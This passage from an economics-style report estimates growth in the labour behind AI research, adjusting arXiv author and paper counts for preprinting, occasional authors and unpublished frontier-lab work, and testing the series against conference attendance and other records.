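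The estimate could be too high or too low. Researchers who hope for a company job may publish more just before they move, which would make the later fall look too large. But those who moved had also been increasing their output faster than the university group, and if that trend would have continued, the true loss is larger than the estimate.

The more serious limitation is that both studies describe people who joined companies while those companies still published a good deal. Miserocchi and colleagues followed each person for five years with data that end in 2023, so everyone in their comparison had moved by 2018. Akcigit and colleagues also stopped with the moves of 2018. Neither study singles out OpenAI or Anthropic. People who joined a frontier laboratory after 2023 have probably cut their publishing more than the people in these studies did.

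An analyst could extend the method to recent years by checking job profiles for the 87,539 people who published in computer science on arXiv in 2021 but not in 2025, and counting those who now work at a frontier laboratory. The analyst could keep those people in the author count for as long as they hold a research job there, and apply the same rule to every earlier year and every employer.

This would still miss engineers and new graduates who never published, and a laboratory that trains its own staff would gradually disappear from the series. Job profiles are also incomplete and self-reported. Census records avoid both problems, but access is restricted, and those Akcigit and colleagues used cover only the United States and end in 2021.

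For the leading companies, the best remaining option is to multiply total staff by an estimate of the share who do research. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI, which an analyst could sort into research and other roles. Because postings describe the jobs a company wants to fill rather than its current staff, they can show at most whether the research share is rising or falling.

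### How much the missing staff matter

Laboratories employ few people compared with the whole field. OpenAI's 4,500 employees of all kinds equal about 1.5 per cent of the 308,583 people who published in computer science on arXiv in 2025. Newer companies seem to publish little. A preprint co-written by the Stanford metascientist John Ioannidis found that private AI companies worth over a billion dollars accounted for one in every thousand AI papers in 2025, and that more than half of them had never taken a leading role in a paper, according to a Science passage quoted by (Roughly) Daily. Many of these companies build products on other firms' models, so they may publish little because they do little research.

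Suppose, as a generous guess, that the number of full-time researchers at frontier laboratories who don't publish rose from 1,000 in 2021 to 15,000 in 2025. Adding them to the count of arXiv's computer science authors would raise the growth of that count from 17.1 to 18.1 log points a year and lower an r of 1.0 to 0.94.

That calculation gives a full-time researcher at a frontier laboratory the same weight as the average arXiv author, who may have spent a few weeks on one paper. The next table gives the laboratory researchers more weight.

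| Publishing authors that equal one laboratory researcher | Growth of the combined series (log points a year) | r, if the published count gives 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.1 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 21.8 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 25.5 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 41.0 | 0.42 |

If low-output authors on arXiv contribute 0.1 FTE each and the others 0.5, the average author in 2025 contributed 0.33, so working time alone justifies a weight of about three. In the data of Akcigit and colleagues for 2011–2021, men doing AI research in industry earned 1.7 times as much as men in academia, and women 1.5 times as much. If pay reflects the value of the work, the weight rises to about five. The top 1 per cent in industry earned five times as much as the top 1 per cent in academia in 2021, so the weight could be much higher for the most sought-after people. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, a later study from Jurowetzki's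 group, reports in its abstract that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions are the most likely to leave for industry, so the people who disappear from the count are not average researchers.

Counting only research relevant to frontier models can raise the weight of laboratory researchers again. If only a tenth of publishing authors do such work, dropping the rest has the same effect on growth as multiplying the weight of every laboratory researcher by ten. Secrecy is therefore a minor correction for a series on machine learning research in general, but it may be among the largest for a series on the research behind frontier models.

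Access to computing power is a poorer reason for a high weight. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's data centres hold the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips, or nearly 400 per employee, though much of that capacity serves customers. More chips let each researcher run more experiments, but an analyst who raises the weight for this reason and also has a series for computing power would count the same chips twice. AI agents also complicate the weighting. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI's researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, had recently been doubling about every month, so a fixed weight per researcher would miss a fast-growing part of the unpublished work.

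## Testing and adjusting a series, with a worked example

An analyst has to guess how much weight to give several groups, including frontier laboratory staff, and each guess changes the growth of the series. Ideally, the analyst could use the history of progress to tell which version of the series is right. If a series measures research input well, the law of motion should fit the growth of efficiency better with that input than without it. Setting λ to zero gives a model without the input, in which progress doesn't depend on how much research people do. Erdil and colleagues say any serious input measure should outperform this model before anyone relies on the measure for predictions.

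### Comparing a series with no input at all

They made the comparison with a likelihood ratio test, which measures how much better the model fits when λ is estimated than when it is fixed at zero. The p-value is the probability of an improvement at least that large if the input had no effect. For US productivity from 1948 to 2014, with the number of researchers as the input, p was 0.13, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. They also refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data, and the estimate of λ was negative in six of them, which would mean that extra researchers slow progress down. They conclude that the data alone give only weak evidence that the number of researchers affects productivity.

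The chess engine Stockfish passes the test, with a p-value of 0.004. Its input series counts tests, so the result is evidence for a measure of experiments, not for a count of people. Erdil and colleagues also fitted the model with and without the input to the first 80 per cent of 255 data points, then used each version to predict the rest. The remaining data were about 16 times as probable under the version with the input as under the version without it.

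They still call this evidence weak, because developers may run more tests when the engine seems to be improving. To rule that out, they needed something that changed the amount of testing without affecting progress in any other way, and they found nothing suitable. Machine learning has the same problem. AlexNet's success drew people into deep learning, so some of the growth in authors resulted from progress.

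The US result doesn't prove that the researcher series is wrong. The number of researchers and the level of productivity rose together so closely that the test had little to work with. Taking logarithms of the law of motion shows why:

ln(growth rate of A) = ln θ − β ln A + λ ln I + noise

This regression has two explanatory variables, ln A and ln I. If their correlation is ρ, the variance of the estimate of λ is proportional to 1/(n(1 − ρ²)), where n is the number of observations. The data therefore estimate λ only as precisely as n(1 − ρ²) observations would if the two variables were uncorrelated. In the US data ρ is 0.974, so 1 − ρ² is 0.051, and 67 years of data are equivalent to about 3 years with uncorrelated variables.

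The ratio r = λ/β can be estimated much more precisely than λ or β alone. If we assume λ is positive, the US estimate of r is 0.25 with a standard error of 0.056, whereas the standard errors of λ and β are each about half the size of the estimate or more. An analyst who assumes that the input matters can therefore estimate r fairly well, but the data provide little evidence for that assumption.

For machine learning, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of efficiency growth per field, so nobody could run the test on their data. The law has three unknowns (θ, β and λ), so estimating them requires growth rates from at least three periods, or four with the simplest kind of noise. Yearly figures would not be enough either. If they were as correlated as the US figures, 13 years of data would be equivalent to only 0.7 independent observations, and an analyst would need about 195 yearly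 observations to get the equivalent of ten.

When efficiency and input both grow at constant rates, ρ is 1 and the effective number of observations is zero. Suppose efficiency grows by 40 log points a year, papers by 30 and authors by 20. The law then fits exactly with an r of 1.33 for papers or 2 for authors. It also fits exactly with λ and β both at zero, which would mean research has no effect, so no statistical test can distinguish between the three.

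An analyst would need years in which the proxies moved differently, for example a period when author numbers levelled off while paper numbers kept growing. If efficiency growth then slowed, that would favour the author series. Comparing many subfields whose author counts grew at different rates could also help, provided ideas get harder to find at a similar pace in each.

### Outside checks on growth

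We can't yet use progress to tell which series is right, so the next best test is to compare a series' growth with growth in records that don't depend on publication. Only growth is useful here, because a constant gap in coverage cancels out.

Conference attendance has the longest record. AI Impacts' *AI conference attendance* reports that six of the seven largest AI conferences had 27,396 attendees in 2018, and that attendance had grown by 21 per cent a year since 2011. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) reports 73,260 attendees at a wider set of conferences in 2024, over 60,000 more than in 2014. The 2014 total must therefore have been below 13,260, so attendance grew by at least 17 log points a year.

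Stanford HAI gives a total of 101,120 attendees for 2025, an apparent jump of 32 log points in one year. But that total includes ACL and IUI, which were missing from the earlier list, and ICCV, which meets only in odd years. The 14 conferences with figures for both years grew from about 73,300 to 86,800 attendees, or 17 log points. NeurIPS accounted for about half of that increase, while attendance fell by 22 per cent at CVPR and 12 per cent at ICML, so no single conference is a reliable check.

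| Measure | Years | Log points a year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance, six large conferences | 2011 to 2018 | 19 | AI Impacts |
| Attendance, up to 15 conferences | 2014 to 2024 | at least 17 | Stanford HAI |
| Attendance, the same 14 conferences | 2024 to 2025 | 17 | Stanford HAI |
| Academic staff working in AI | 2015 to 2024 | about 8 | Chen and colleagues |
| Authors, arXiv AI categories | 2010–2012 to 2023–2025 | 29.5 | Li and colleagues |
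| Authors, arXiv computer science | 2021 to 2025 | 17.1 | Li and colleagues |
| Authors, DBLP computer science | 2010–2012 to 2021–2023 | 6.7 | Li and colleagues |

After 2021, attendance grew about as fast as the number of arXiv computer science authors, but much more slowly than the number of authors in the AI categories. Full venues could explain some of that gap, but they could explain all of it only if the share of researchers who attend had fallen by up to 70 per cent between 2014 and 2024. Other changes pushed attendance up relative to the size of the field, since new conferences joined the total and the figures include people who attended online. Attendance rose sharply when the pandemic moved conferences online in 2020 and was back to its earlier level by 2022, so a series that starts or ends in those two years would be misleading.

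Counts of doctoral graduates would be a useful second check because they include trained researchers who don't publish. But they measure the flow of people into the workforce, and they lag a boom by the years it takes to complete a doctorate. Degree figures for computer science as a whole are too broad for this check. Forethought cites a twentyfold increase in US master's degrees between 1970 and 2014, or 6.8 log points a year. The number of DBLP authors grew at almost the same rate, but the two series overlap for only a few years, so the match is little evidence for either.

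Data on people's careers come closest to measuring the workforce. Stanford HAI uses a dataset from the company Zeki that tracks AI authors and inventors outside China. It lists 220,520 in the United States and 50,460 in India for 2025. These figures are levels, but the dataset goes back to 2010, so an analyst with access could calculate growth. Because Zeki finds people through their papers, datasets and models, it would miss many of the same people as an author count. Employment records, such as the US Census data that Akcigit and colleagues used, avoid that problem, but they end in 2021.

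Researchers can easily find a check that agrees with the series they favour. AI patent grants grew by 25 log points a year between 2010 and 2024, close to arXiv's 29, but patents depend on law and company strategy, and three-quarters of those granted in 2024 were Chinese. AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub grew by 58 log points a year between 2011 and 2025, but most are personal or experimental. Attendance is more relevant than either, and it suggests the arXiv rate is too high.

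### The sign and size of each correction

The next table lists the corrections for arXiv's AI categories between 2010–2012 and 2023–2025, in log points a year. A minus sign means that the count grew faster than labour, so the analyst has to subtract the correction from the count's growth rate.

| Source of error | Paper count | Author count | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| More researchers post preprints | −14 to −6 | −14 to −6 | Rise measured, starting level assumed |
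| Studies split into several papers | −2.6 to −0.1 | about 0 | Measured at one conference in one year, earlier level assumed |
| Coauthors who contribute little | 0 | −1.5 to 0 | Measured gap between all authors and first authors |
| More occasional authors | about 0 | −2.7 to −0.7 | Shares measured for 2021 and 2025, the rest assumed |
| AI writing help up to 2025 | −0.6 to 0 | about 0 | Upper limit from a disputed estimate |
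| Different people with the same name | 0 | 0 to +1 | Assumed, from an invented field |
| Unpublished research | +2 or more | +0.5 to +2.9 | Partly measured up to 2019, the rest assumed |

The largest correction by far is for the spread of preprinting, which affects both paper and author counts. Most other corrections are smaller than the difference between two databases. They also partly cancel in an author count, because occasional authors inflate it while shared names and secrecy make it grow too slowly.

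The table omits the surge of AI-produced papers in 2026, which would raise average growth at ICLR by about 8 log points a year if the series ran to the 2027 conference. It also omits any adjustment for relevance to frontier models. Counting only language-model papers raised growth between 2022 and 2024 by 54 log points a year, but that changes what the series measures rather than correcting an error in it.

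### A worked adjustment

The example starts with papers in arXiv's AI categories and ends with an estimate for the labour behind AI research in general. Each row of the table shows the change and the growth rate that remains, in log points a year.

| Step | Change | Growth after the step | Measured or assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count papers | – | 28.8 | Measured |
| Count authors instead | +0.7 | 29.5 | Measured |
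| Remove the spread of preprinting | −13.8 to −6.2 | 15.7 to 23.3 | Rise measured, starting level assumed |
| Give occasional authors less weight | −2.7 to −0.7 | 13.0 to 22.6 | Mostly assumed |
| Stop before the 2026 jump | 0 | 13.0 to 22.6 | Choice of end date |
| Add unpublished work | +0.5 to +2.9 | 13.5 to 25.5 | Low end partly measured, high end assumed |

**From papers to authors.** The number of authors grew slightly faster than the number of papers, so this step adds 0.7. An analyst who suspects that many added coauthors did little could count only first authors, which would subtract 0.8.

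The correction for preprinting depends on how common preprinting was in 2010. If the share of authors who preprint rose from 5 to 30 per cent, that would have added 13.8 log points a year to growth in the author count. A rise from 20 to 45 per cent would have added 6.2. The correction should probably be no more than about 14.2 log points a year, because that is how much faster the number of authors grew in arXiv computer science than in DBLP.

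As with papers, comparing fields within arXiv supports the low end of the result. Li and colleagues find that the number of authors in the AI categories grew 9.1 log points a year faster than in computer science as a whole. Adding that to DBLP's 6.7 gives 15.8, almost the same as the 15.7 in the table. The true rate is lower if preprinting spread faster in AI than in computer science as a whole.

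**Occasional authors.** The share of authors with less than a quarter of a paper each rose by about 8 percentage points between 2021 and 2025. The small correction assumes that the share did not change before 2021, and that each of these authors contributes 0.1 FTE and every other author 0.5. The large correction assumes that the share rose at the same pace for all 13 years and that these authors contribute nothing. The small correction is probably closer to the truth, because Li and colleagues found the rise even among authors who had been on arXiv for at least four years, which is what we would expect if author lists were getting longer.

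**The 2026 jump.** The last year is 2025, so this step changes nothing.

**Unpublished work.** Akcigit and colleagues measured a shift of researchers into industry up to 2019. Researchers in industry are less likely to publish, so the shift implies that the number of researchers grew about 0.5 log points a year faster than the number who published. The low end assumes that this continued to 2025.

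The high end adds 15,000 full-time researchers at frontier laboratories who don't publish, each weighted as five publishing authors. If AI's share of authors matches its 64 per cent share of computer science papers on arXiv, the AI categories had about 200,000 authors in 2025. The laboratory researchers would then add the equivalent of 75,000 more authors, which would raise growth by 2.4 log points a year over 13 years.

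The result is growth of 13.5 to 25.5 log points a year, or 14 to 29 per cent. Over 13 years, labour would have grown between 6-fold and 28-fold, while the number of papers grew 42-fold. This range assumes that every error could lie at the same extreme. If the errors are independent and each range is equally reliable, a range of about 15 to 24 log points is more reasonable. Conference attendance, at 17 to 19, falls inside both ranges. The count of academic staff and Stanford HAI's count of AI publications, both at about 8, fall below them, but their coverage is different, so neither is a strong reason to lower the estimate.

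The effect on r shows how precise the count has to be. If software efficiency grew by 23.4 log points a year, r would be 1.2 at the midpoint of the range for labour growth, 19.5. Across the whole range, r runs from 0.92 to 1.73, and the unadjusted paper count gives 0.81. Distinguishing 1.2 from the threshold of 1.0 requires knowing labour growth to within about 4 log points a year, but the range extends 6 points either side of its midpoint. The range is this wide mostly because the share of authors who posted preprints in 2010 is unknown. If knowing that share fixed the preprinting correction at 10 log points, r would lie between 1.08 and 1.35. With the estimate of 110 log points a year for language models, r would be between 4.3 and 8.1, so errors of this size in the labour count could not bring it near 1. But that ratio compares progress in one kind of model with labour across all of AI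 and, like the first ratio, leaves out the growth of computing power.
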